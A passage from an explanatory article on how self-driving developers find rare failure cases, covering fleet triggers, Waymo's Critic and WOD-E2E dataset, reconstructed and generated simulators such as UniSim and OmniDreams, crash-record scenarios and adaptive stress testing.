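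Saving clips when the driver and the shadow-mode software disagree can capture situations that nobody has listed, because no one has to specify the cause in advance. Many disagreements don't indicate a mistake, however. A driver may pull around a parked van while the software would have waited, and both choices may be fine. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so the recording cannot show what would have happened if the software had been driving.

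Flicker in a network's detections is a sign of error that can be found without human review. A real lorry does not disappear for a thirtieth of a second, so if a network detects one in ten frames, loses it in the eleventh and detects it again in the twelfth, the network has probably made a mistake. Tesla looked for related contradictions, such as one camera detecting something that another missed. These checks work well for inconsistent errors but miss consistent ones, such as labelling a flare as a tail light in every frame and from every camera.

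The trigger for police officers is a detector written for one kind of object. Karpathy's examples of such objects include a tyre on the road, a shopping cart and a bicycle on the back of a car. Starting from a hundred recordings, such a detector can collect thousands more, but someone first has to think of the object and find the initial hundred. The detector also takes its input from a layer of the driving network, so it cannot find flares if the network has not learned to represent them in that layer.

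In 2021 Tesla had 221 triggers, which its engineers had written by hand. When an audience member asked whether Tesla could automate this work, Karpathy replied that general triggers would not represent the network's errors correctly. He gave the example of entering and leaving tunnels, where a person has to guess that the change of light will be difficult.

His answer shows a weakness in using fleet clips to find conditions engineers haven't anticipated. The triggers that depend least on human foresight, such as interventions and disagreements, also bring in a lot of irrelevant material, while the most precise detectors can only find more of what engineers already have in mind.

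### What it costs to collect one rare situation

An invented example shows why a trigger needs a second filter. A fleet drives 30 million miles a day and meets a certain situation once per 10 million miles, or three times a day. The trigger catches half of these encounters and also fires falsely once per 1,000 miles. The company therefore receives an average of 1.5 true clips and 30,000 false ones each day.

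One false alarm per 1,000 miles is about one a month for a single driver, but across the fleet it means that only one clip in 20,000 shows the event being sought. If every clip lasts ten seconds, watching one day's uploads takes 83 hours.

Suppose the company adds a larger network on its servers that keeps 90 percent of the true clips and only one in a thousand of the false ones. The table also includes a looser trigger, which catches 90 percent of encounters but fires falsely once per 100 miles.

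| Method | True clips a day | False clips a day | Time to watch one day's clips | Days to collect 100 true clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger alone | 1.5 | 30,000 | 83 hours | 67 |
| Looser trigger alone | 2.7 | 300,000 | 833 hours | 37 |
| Original trigger and server filter | 1.35 | 30 | 5 minutes | 74 |
| Looser trigger and server filter | 2.43 | 300 | 50 minutes | 41 |

With the server filter, the looser trigger nearly halves the wait and takes only 50 minutes of viewing a day. But the cars still have to upload all 300,000 false clips before the server can reject them. At 1.5 gigabytes each, those clips total 450 terabytes a day for one trigger, and Tesla had 221 triggers.

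The example also assumes that the company knows its trigger catches half of the encounters, so it can double its count of 1.5 a day to get three. In practice the catch rate is hard to measure, because missed encounters leave no clips. Continuous recordings from even a sample of cars are therefore better than triggered clips for estimating frequencies.

### How Waymo reviews driverless driving

A driverless car has no driver whose interventions could serve as a trigger. If a Waymo car waits 40 seconds too long in front of the officer, nothing in the car marks the wait as a mistake. Waymo uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to find such mistakes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the Critic works with two other systems: the Driver, which drives the car, and the Simulator, which produces the traffic for training and testing.

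All three come from one large model, which Waymo adapts to each task. These versions are too large to run in a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them. The small Critic models search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes, including unsafe or illegal behaviour, uncomfortable braking and slow progress through a turn. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities to find things to improve.

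Waymo distinguishes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in simulation, where the Simulator and the Critic supply the traffic and the rewards or penalties. The outer loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless cars.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same event, for instance following the officer's signal after three seconds, and uses it as training data.
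3. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

In the second step, Waymo has to construct an acceptable response, because a clip of a driverless car's mistake shows only the mistake. Tesla's clips from customers' cars usually include an acceptable response already, since they record what the human driver did.

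Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". That risk remains when the Driver and Critic derive from the same model. If that model has never learned what a flare in an officer's hand means, the Driver may ignore the signal and the Critic may find nothing wrong with the log. The Critic has some advantages, since it can examine the whole event afterwards and does not have to decide within a fraction of a second. Even so, complaints from riders and police are valuable because they do not depend on Waymo's model. So are outside recordings, such as those that school buses in Austin made of Waymo cars passing them.

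### Rare scenes in 6.4 million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually concrete account of how a company picks rare scenes out of its logs. The Waymo researchers built a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end driving software.

The researchers first filtered the logs automatically. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects in the logs and tracked their movements, so the researchers could write rules to find situations such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road, and vehicles cutting in aggressively. For one category, they used Gemini, Google's general AI model, to search for particular unusual objects. A clip of the officer in the smoke would have had a good chance of being selected, because the criteria include uniformed people directing traffic at construction zones, emergency vehicles blocking the road, and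 fire at the roadside.

To check this method, Xu and colleagues applied it to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. People then reviewed those and accepted 30 percent, which leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or about 0.03 percent of the total.

That figure is a share of miles, so it does not mean that something rare happens once every 3,000 miles. It also depends on what the researchers count as rare. A crowded junction with a stop sign can qualify, though most drivers would hardly remember it.

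More importantly, the 30 percent acceptance rate measures false alarms, not how many rare scenes the rules missed. To estimate that, people would have to watch a random sample of the other 6.38 million miles. If they watched 3,000 miles and found nothing, then by the rule of three the rejected logs could still contain up to about 6,400 rare miles, three times as many as the method found. To show that the filter missed no more than it found, they would have to watch about 9,300 miles without finding a rare scene. That is about 310 hours of video at 30 miles per hour, which a company could easily afford to have reviewed.

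Xu and colleagues put 2,037 clips in the training set, 479 in a validation set for checking progress and 1,505 in the test set. Some cities appear only in the test set, which makes it harder for software to score well by memorizing particular streets.

Xu and colleagues also had to decide what counts as good driving in the test. Researchers often measure the average distance between the path the software proposes and the path the recorded car took. This penalises software that brakes for a fallen scooter when the recorded car steered around it, even if both responses would have been safe. So Xu and colleagues had a model generate up to 64 paths for the critical moment in a clip, and trained raters picked three. The raters scored each path from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

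Software gets the full score of a rated path if its proposed path stays close enough to it. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the proposed path must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The score drops quickly beyond those limits. For example, a proposed path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The software receives the highest score it gets from any of the three rated paths, with a minimum of 4.

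The choice of measure affects which software looks good. The entry WayNet had one of the smallest average distances from the recorded path but scored much lower than most competitors against the raters' paths. Another, HMVLM, did worse than many on distance but came near the top on the raters' measure. The raters' method is still an open-loop test, because they judged each path against what the other road users did in the recording.

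### Whose miles count

Tesla and Waymo disagree about which driving a company can learn most from. Tesla relies mainly on its customers, who either drive manually or supervise the software. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported in 2021 that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car it sells, while its competitors gathered data with a small number of cars full of expensive sensors. Tesla's Elluswamy shows recordings of near-crashes from ordinary manual driving and argues that nobody could stage such events because they involve too many vehicles at particular speeds and positions.

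This argument is strong for events that come from outside the car. The invented fleet above, driving 30 million miles a day, would meet the rare situation 100 times in about a month, while a driverless fleet that covers two million miles a week would need almost ten years. The larger fleet also visits more places, and its cars do not have to drive themselves well to be useful, because a car can record an overturned lorry while its owner steers around it.

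Waymo believes nothing can replace driverless miles. It used to rely heavily on manual driving for data, but it now has far more driverless miles than manual ones.

For situations that the car itself causes, Waymo has the better argument. If the software in a supervised car does not understand the officer and stops in the middle of the junction, the driver presses the accelerator after three seconds and ends the situation. If a driverless car stops there, vehicles behind start to pull around, a fire engine cannot get through, the officer knocks on the window, and the car has to respond to each of these. A billion supervised miles may contain no recording of this, because the driver steps in every time.

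Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but "doesn't settle the debate". Waymo's practice is also less strict than its slogan, since the clips that Xu and colleagues published came from both autonomous and manual driving. Presumably, an unusual scene is useful whether the software or a person was driving.

In June 2026, in a second talk under the same title, Elluswamy said that Tesla was running taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and that 1.3 million vehicles had its supervised software. He showed one of the driverless cars swerving around cyclists who had fallen into its path. Tesla can therefore now collect both kinds of recordings, though its driverless fleet has much less experience than Waymo's.

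In the same talk, Elluswamy said that the first version of Tesla's software for China worked with "literally zero China data", and showed it reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. If software transfers this well, a company needs fewer recordings from each new place, and a huge worldwide fleet is less of an advantage. But a few videos are not enough to establish how well it transfers, because Tesla chose them and they do not show how often the software failed on similar roads.

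The most useful evidence would be a breakdown of faults by how the company first found them. If Waymo published how many of its serious faults first appeared after it removed the human driver, and how many of those a supervised fleet of Tesla's size would have met earlier, outsiders could judge how much supervised and driverless miles each help to find faults.

### What clips leave out

The hardest cases to find are those in which nothing seems to happen. Suppose a driver sees an officer's flare, slows gently and follows the signal, without braking hard or taking over from the software. If the software in shadow mode also slows, but for the car in front and not the flare, its action matches the driver's and no trigger fires. The same software may later encounter a flare with no car in front and drive past it.

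A company can reduce this problem by saving some clips at random. If each car in the invented fleet saved one random mile in every 10,000, the company would receive 3,000 miles a day that no trigger had selected. This sample would work very well for checking how often triggers miss fairly common things, but it would include the situation that occurs once per 10 million miles only about once every nine years.

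Triggers that compare the software with a human also fail when both make the same mistake. If most drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign and the software has learned to do the same, shadow mode records no disagreement. Elluswamy regards learning from people as a strength, and in a post that Teslarati quotes, he argued that robots trained on human behaviour come to share human values. Yet in his June talk he said that some people drive dangerously for no good reason. Tesla therefore has to decide which human behaviour to copy, and it cannot do so by checking whether the software agrees with the driver.

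The human driver and the software can also miss the same thing. If neither notices a pedestrian in dark clothes beside an unlit road, and the car passes with half a metre to spare, the log may contain no sign of danger. A better network might later find the pedestrian, but only if the car saved the clip for some other reason. Smaller fleets can more easily keep complete logs, which engineers can search again when they have a better network or a new idea. A new trigger cannot recover data that cars have already discarded.

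Clips also come only from where the fleet goes. Customers' cars are mostly driven near where customers live, and careful owners stay at home in a blizzard. A driverless fleet records even less variety, because the company keeps it inside the operational design domain. The Good–Turing estimate does not correct for this, so a fleet may have almost stopped recording anything new and still be unprepared for a city with trams.

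When a human driver intervenes, the clip does not show whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Suppose a supervised car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its driver brakes 40 metres before a pedestrian. The car can slow at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The software might have started braking at 30 metres, in which case the driver was only being cautious, or at 20 metres, in which case the car would have hit the pedestrian at 5 metres per second. The video would be the same either way.

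If the car also saved the software's plan at the moment of the takeover, engineers may find that the plan was to brake a second later. But the software revises its plan many times a second, so it might not have followed that one. To find out what it would have done, engineers have to simulate the scene from that moment with the software still driving, and calculate how the pedestrian and the other traffic would have responded.

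## How simulated driving is built, from replayed recordings to generated scenes

Engineers can run such a simulation in four main ways, and the same recording can look like a pass in one and a crash in another. Suppose a supervised car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry 30 metres ahead. The driver immediately brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops 7.5 metres short of the pedestrian, who keeps walking across the road. A van is following 15 metres behind the car. Its driver brakes equally hard half a second later and stops 7.5 metres from the car's bumper.

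The developer's new software would have braked a second later than the driver but harder, at 8 metres per second squared, and stopped just under a metre from the pedestrian. To count that as a pass, the developer needs to know how the van and the pedestrian would have reacted, and whether the software would have detected the pedestrian in time.

### Log replay

In log replay, as in the open-loop test of the cut-in, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Log replay takes little computing, and the movements come from real traffic.

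The replayed van starts slowing half a second after the human driver braked and half a second before the new software brakes, so it stops 14 metres behind the car and the test shows no problem. A real van driver would have waited for the car's brake lights. With the same half-second delay and braking as in the recording, the van would have hit the stationary car at about 3 metres per second, with the pedestrian less than a metre from the car's front bumper.

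Replay can therefore hide a real collision as well as produce a false one, as it did in the cut-in. The replayed pedestrian is just as unreliable, because it walks on at the recorded moment, whereas a real person might wait or run if the car weren't slowing.

Despite these faults, the self-driving industry tested mainly on replayed sensor data or by driving more miles, according to *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Canadian self-driving truck company Waabi. Replay remains a sound test for software that drives almost exactly as the recorded driver did, but developers mostly want to test software that drives differently.

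### Traffic that reacts

A simple way to make the van react is to control it with a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following another vehicle. It sets the van's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing, so the van brakes in response to the car's braking. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such simulated drivers are too accommodating and lack the variety of real ones.

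Many researchers now train networks to drive the other vehicles. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 9.1 seconds long with ten positions per second, and trains in three stages:

1. The network learns to predict each road user's next short piece of movement from the map and everyone's recent movements, much as a language model predicts the next word.
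2. The network continues from its own predictions instead of from the recording. This prepares it for small mistakes that would otherwise carry it into positions that the recordings never contain.
3. A program scores complete simulated runs and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely.

Researchers commonly measure a simulator's realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the test as requiring a simulator to produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups the measures into three categories. Kinematic measures cover speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Interactive measures cover time to collision, distance to the nearest object and collisions. Map-based measures cover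 distance to the road edge and leaving the road. In 2025 the challenge added a check for running red lights.

For each measure, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures and finds the probability it gives to the recorded value. If the van was travelling at 9 metres per second at some moment, and 8 of the 32 simulated vans fall into the same speed range, the recorded speed gets a probability of 0.25. If none do, its probability is almost zero. The program combines the results into a weighted score between 0 and 1, in which collisions count more than closeness, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

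*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, below the best learned models. But SUMO needs much less computing power, and engineers can work out why one of its vehicles braked.

A high realism score does not guarantee sensible driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a network that imitated 52 days of human driving got the highest realism score, 0.755, but crashed more often than networks that scored about 0.725. Those networks had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, with some human data added. In the near-miss, a van controlled by an imitating network might hit the car for no realistic reason, and the developer would wrongly blame its own software.

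The score has other limits. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that it covers only selected road users, mainly those with long enough recordings, so a vehicle that drives absurdly at the edge of the scene may not affect it. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains simulated traffic using the score as the reward. This can make the traffic more realistic, but the score is then weaker evidence of realism, because the network was trained to raise it.

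Recordings of normal traffic seldom contain accidents, and this "curse of rarity" is the most serious problem for safety testing. If the van brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it avoids the car only if its driver reacts within about 0.44 seconds. At 8 metres per second squared, the driver has a second to react. The new software's test result therefore depends on how quickly van drivers react and how hard they brake in an emergency, and the network has few examples from which to learn either.

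### Rebuilding what the sensors recorded

A traffic simulator can represent the pedestrian and the van as boxes on a map. This is enough to test how the software plans, but not whether it would have detected a person emerging from behind a lorry. Testing detection requires camera images from places where the recorded car never was, such as 2 or 3 metres to the side if the software steers around the pedestrian instead of braking.

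Yang and colleagues' simulator, UniSim, produces such images from a single recorded drive. It first separates the static background from the moving road users. It stores the background as a three-dimensional grid of numbers that describe shape and appearance. Lidar measurements show which cells are near solid surfaces, so UniSim can ignore most of the empty air. It assigns each moving vehicle a short code, which a network shared by all vehicles turns into a grid. The network learns from the other vehicles what the unrecorded side of a car probably looks like.

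To compute a pixel, UniSim follows a line from the camera into the scene and samples points along it. Each point has an opacity α between 0 and 1, and its weight is that opacity multiplied by the share of light that the nearer points let through:

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

With opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.09, so the second point mostly determines the pixel, as it should if a surface lies there. Another network turns the weighted result into the final image. During training, a program compares these images with the recorded ones and adjusts the grids and networks until the two match closely. UniSim can then move, remove or add vehicles and calculate camera images and lidar measurements.

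Gaussian splatting, a newer method, represents the scene as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids and projects them onto the image. It usually produces images faster, and NVIDIA uses it in its NuRec simulator.

Reconstructed recordings can also be used for vehicles other than the one that made them. In *Introducing UniSim, one of the core groundbreaking technologies powering Waabi World*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun (2023), describes taking a car's recording and raising the simulated sensors to the height of a truck's.

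Yang and colleagues tested UniSim on PandaSet, a public collection of 103 eight-second scenes from San Francisco. They measured how far the statistics of simulated images differed from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. UniSim scored 74.7 when they moved the car's path 2 metres sideways and 97.5 at 3 metres, while the best of the three older methods they tried scored 112.6 and 135.8. UniSim was a clear improvement, but its images still got worse as the camera moved away from the recorded route.

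UniSim also tested a vehicle detector, trained on real images, on simulated ones. The detector scored 40.9 on real images, 40.2 on simulated images of the same drives and 37.0 on simulated images with the path shifted by 2 metres. There are no real images from the shifted path to compare against, so some of the drop may come from a harder viewpoint rather than from bad images.

The detector's scores were nearly equal on the original route, but a complete driving system planned differently when Yang and colleagues fed it real and simulated images of the same moments. Across nine scenes, its planned position five seconds ahead differed by about 6 metres on average. This research system relies on one front camera and may be unusually sensitive, but the result is a reason to compare what a car would do as well as what it detects.

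UniSim also treats each moving object as rigid, so walking pedestrians, the kind of object that matters most in the near-miss, come out blurred. It cannot change the lighting or make turn signals blink, and areas outside the original camera view contain visible errors. If the driving software fails to detect the simulated pedestrian, the cause may be a fault in the software or just the blurred image.

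### Generating the scene

A world model learns to generate what the sensors would record next, given the vehicle's actions. It avoids some of these problems because it does not need a recording of every surface. It has learned from large amounts of video what the far side of a lorry or a walking person usually looks like, so it can fill in what the cameras missed, although these plausible details may not match what was there.

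In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Engineers have three ways to control the Waymo version:

- Driving actions determine where the car goes, so engineers can ask what would have happened if it had continued instead of yielding.
- Scene layouts determine the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do.
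- Language prompts change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

In the near-miss, an engineer could move the pedestrian closer, change the afternoon to a snowy night, or let the new software swerve. Waymo has also shown scenes that its cars would rarely record, including a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

The model generates lidar data as well as camera images, and Waymo trained it further to convert what it learned from ordinary video into lidar measurements for Waymo's own sensors. The lidar data makes the scenes more useful to Waymo, whose software relies on lidar. Engineers can also start from dashcam footage. The rarest scenes are the hardest to check, because a fleet that has never driven near a tornado has no lidar recording to compare with the simulated one.

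Tesla also has a generated simulator. Elluswamy has described a network that takes the current scene and the car's next action and produces matching video for all eight of the car's cameras. Tesla can start it from a recorded incident and let newer software drive, or alter the incident, for instance by making another vehicle cut in. As with Waymo's World Model, the public evidence is mostly videos the company selected.

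NVIDIA has published more detail. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe a world model that they trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams starts from one camera image and a description of the scene, then works in a loop:

1. The driving software receives the latest images and chooses a path.
2. A simulation program called AlpaSim moves the car along that path and moves the other road users along theirs.
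3. The simulator draws the new situation as a plain diagram from the camera's position, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
4. OmniDreams combines the diagram with a text prompt and its own most recent images. It starts from random noise and turns the noise into the next few images in two steps.
5. The driving software receives these images, and the loop begins again.

The realistic images alone do not make the traffic realistic. If the boxes follow paths from a recording, the van again brakes before the car does. To make the van react, AlpaSim has to use a traffic model, which has the weaknesses described above.

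The loop also introduces a delay. With four cameras, OmniDreams generates 16 images at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video, and AlpaSim has to set the car's path for that whole period before OmniDreams generates the images. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time. In the near-miss, the new software stops the car less than a metre from the pedestrian, so an extra delay of about 60 milliseconds would cause a collision. A developer might then spend a week looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator. Basant and colleagues want future models to generate one image at a time.

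Researchers compared OmniDreams with NuRec by running four versions of driving software through 501 scenes in both. The versions ranked in the same order in each, which the researchers take as evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Three of the four versions were the same software with four, two or one cameras, so most simulators ought to rank them correctly. NVIDIA had derived the fourth from OmniDreams itself. AlpaSim also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where a reconstruction already works well.

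In a separate comparison, Basant and colleagues replayed the same drives through NuRec and OmniDreams and found similar image quality near the recorded path. Farther from the path, NuRec images deteriorated quickly, while OmniDreams images remained much more stable. Waymo likewise says that reconstructions made with Gaussian splatting break down when the new route differs too much from the original.

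Developers can combine the methods. Basant and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams to clean up the blur and ghost images in reconstructions. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real event and then switches to generated sensor data. For the near-miss, a developer could use the recording until the new software behaves differently from the driver, and generate only what follows.

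### How errors build up

A world model generates each group of images partly from the ones it has just produced. If it slightly smears a pedestrian's leg, the next group starts from the smeared leg and may smear it further. Ordinary training does not prepare the model well for this, because the preceding images in training are clean recordings, while in use they are the model's own imperfect output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

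Basant and colleagues reduced it with a method called Self Forcing, in which the model generates a video from its own earlier images during training and a program corrects the result as a whole. They then continued the training with guidance from a second model, called a teacher, that could process a longer stretch of video. To see how much this helped, they generated 20-second drives and measured how far each five-second part was from real video.

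| Training | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a short view | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Continued with a longer view | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The extra training reduced the error in the last five seconds by about a third, but the error still nearly tripled over the 20 seconds. NVIDIA advertises "stable multi-minute rollouts without obvious visual collapse". Both can be true, since a video can drift far from real footage before a person thinks it looks broken. The driving software might respond to smaller changes, such as a lane line that gradually fades.

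OmniDreams also has a short visual memory. With four cameras, it works from the latest 32 images, about one second of video, plus the opening image. If the pedestrian disappears behind the lorry for two seconds, the diagram can preserve their position, but their coat may look different when they reappear.

Drift matters little in the near-miss, which lasts a few seconds, but more in encounters such as a car waiting for an officer at a junction, which can easily last a minute. Waymo acknowledges longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, but says a more efficient version of its model can run them with much less computing while keeping the scenes realistic.

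### Where the scenarios come from

A simulator needs a starting situation, and fleet logs are the most direct source. NVIDIA's engineers search theirs by caption, appearance, the car's path and the objects present. For evaluation, they set aside 5,000 clips chosen to be more varied than ordinary driving, including pushchairs, snow, railway crossings and accident scenes. Developers can also recombine logs. *ECoSim* transfers one road user's behaviour to another in similar surroundings, so a pedestrian's dash across one street can be given to a pedestrian on a different street.

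Engineers write other scenarios by hand, often as a catalogue of types with adjustable values, like the grid of 21 driving behaviours mentioned earlier. An entry might be "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle", with a range of distances, walking speeds and car speeds. Like the grid, the catalogue omits whatever nobody listed, such as a child who runs out after the pedestrian.

Engineers can describe a scene in a text prompt, and researchers also use language models to suggest dangerous situations. This is quick, but "a pedestrian steps out suddenly" does not specify whether the car is 20 or 30 metres away. In the near-miss, one metre determines whether the car hits the pedestrian, so engineers still need to control the distances.

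Crash records supply simulations with events that were clearly dangerous. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examined the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler was part of Waymo's driverless taxi area in 2021. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the researchers left out crashes that did not match situations Waymo's cars could face there, reconstructed the rest, and simulated what Waymo's software would have done.

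Claims Journal (2021), an insurance publication, gives the total as 72 crashes, of which 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist. 9to5Google reports that Waymo's software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. When the software replaced the road user responding to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes. It reduced the severity of some of the others and failed only in crashes where another vehicle hit it from behind.

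The result for the 52 crashes is valuable but not very surprising, because software that obeys speed limits and stops at red lights will not reproduce a crash caused by speeding through a red light. The 82 percent result is better evidence of driving skill, although Waymo's own researchers both chose the crashes and built the simulations.

Crash records of this kind have a more basic weakness for finding unknown hazards, which is that they contain only human drivers' crashes. A driverless car may fail in ways that humans seldom do, such as stopping in front of a fire engine because it misunderstood an officer. The Chandler crashes could not show whether Waymo's software would make that mistake.

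Lu and colleagues use human crash data to make simulated traffic behave dangerously in believable ways. They use seven numbers to describe the relative position, direction and speeds of the tested car and another vehicle. They then train a network on only risky examples to find patterns in these numbers. During a simulation, an ordinary traffic model moves the vehicles. When the program detects a risk, it adjusts this model so that the next movements resemble those in the crash data. A van can then drive normally for several seconds before braking too late, whereas many older methods place vehicles on a collision course from the start.

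### Waabi's case for simulation before road miles

Waabi draws the strongest conclusion from these methods. In a 2022 explanation of its simulator, Waabi World, it argues that a company could not expose a vehicle to enough varied situations on real roads "in our lifetimes", so the software should do most of its learning and testing in simulation before going onto the road. Waabi wants the software's failures to happen in the simulator because it considers waiting for them on the road "far too dangerous".

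Waabi also expects to learn faster this way. Copies of its software can practise on a motorway, in a suburb and in rush-hour traffic at the same time, and all of them update the same driving system. A copy that causes a collision while merging can try again immediately, first braking to let the other vehicle pass and later learning to accelerate slightly and merge smoothly. Engineers can test a new sensor arrangement without first spending months fitting the sensors, recording new data and labelling it. As the driving software improves, an AI system searches for scenarios that the software still handles badly.

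This argument is most convincing for known types of danger. No responsible company would run a thousand real tests in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a truck, and it could not vary the distance one metre at a time in such tests. Simulation is also the only practical way to repeat the test after every software update.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to drive few road miles. Waabi itself says that software must behave the same way in simulation as on the road, and it later reported a realism score of 99.7 percent. Waabi World also builds its scenes from sensor recordings, so someone has to drive in those places first, although a recording that contains nothing dangerous can still provide the setting for thousands of dangerous scenarios.

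### What has to be in the simulator first

In all four kinds of simulator, the software can fail only at hazards that a person or a model has represented. Log replay contains only what a vehicle recorded. Learned traffic varies the behaviour in its training data, and a reconstruction shows the objects that the sensors captured or an engineer added. Generated worlds cover the widest range of hazards, because a model such as Genie 3 has learned from far more than driving footage. Waymo can therefore test situations "never directly observed by our fleet", such as an encounter with an elephant, but an engineer still had to request that scene.

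Basant and colleagues found that pasting an unusual animal into the opening image without adding a box for it to the diagram made the two inputs conflict, and the video often became distorted. They trained another version of the model with some of the boxes missing, so that it learned to keep an object moving plausibly without one. This helps with any unusual object someone thinks to paste in.

The simulator may also have no way to represent the detail that makes a scene difficult. In OmniDreams' diagram, the officer in the smoke is a box with a position, a size and a direction. The box is the same whether the officer is waving the car through or ordering it to stop, and the text prompts mostly describe general conditions such as weather and lighting. The gesture is therefore set only when the world model draws the officer's arms, and the diagram doesn't record it. The test can show whether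 the car hits the officer, but to find out whether the car obeyed, a person or an automatic judge such as Waymo's Critic would first have to interpret the gesture from the generated video.

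## Experiments that search for failures and train on them

A developer with a working simulator still has to choose which scenes to run, and small differences between scenes can change the outcome. In the near-miss above, the new software stops just short of a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, but at 29 metres it would hit them at 1 metre per second. The pedestrian's distance and walking speed, the gap to the van and the van driver's reaction time can each take many values, and most combinations are harmless. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for the harmful ones, and some then train the driving software on what they find.

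The simplest method is random sampling. A tester estimates how often each parameter value occurs in real traffic and has a computer draw scenes at those frequencies. The share of runs that end in a crash directly estimates how often the software would crash in such encounters. But if the software crashes in one encounter in a million, a tester who runs a million scenes has a 37 percent chance of seeing no crashes.

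### A learner that looks for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a learning program. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. At each step of the simulation, the program sets whatever is uncertain around the tested system, which for a car could be a pedestrian's acceleration and sensor errors. The program improves through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and it works without information about the tested software's internals.

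A learner rewarded only for crashes could make the pedestrian sprint into the car every time. The usual design therefore rewards the learner at every step with the logarithm of the probability of the values it picked, and applies a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the most probable run that ends in a failure earns the highest total reward.

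For example, two runs of ten steps might both end in a collision. In the first, the pedestrian does something slightly unusual at every step, with a probability of 0.2 each time, so the whole run has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. In the second, nine steps are ordinary, with a probability of 0.6 each, and the other has a sensor error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the whole run has a probability of about 1 in a million. The learner receives −16.1 for the first run and −13.8 for the second, so training favors the sensor error.

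*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. A deep neural network found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently, than a search through a branching tree of choices. This early version needed a new search for every starting position, so it could not use what it had learned from a pedestrian at 30 metres to test one at 29. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) redesigned the learner to avoid these separate searches and tried it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road.

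Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another. Before each software update, a developer could use it to search for scenes outside the old tests in which the new version crashes and the old one doesn't.

The learner keeps finding the same types of failure, and it tends to find ones that no driver could avoid. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, so hitting a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead is little evidence of a fault in the software. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

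Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a system fails a test that its vehicle could not physically pass. They argue that most methods built around critical scenes produce false rejections because they ignore what the vehicle can do. An engineer looking for faults to repair can discard these scenes, but a tester measuring the crash rate has to count them because unavoidable collisions still injure people.

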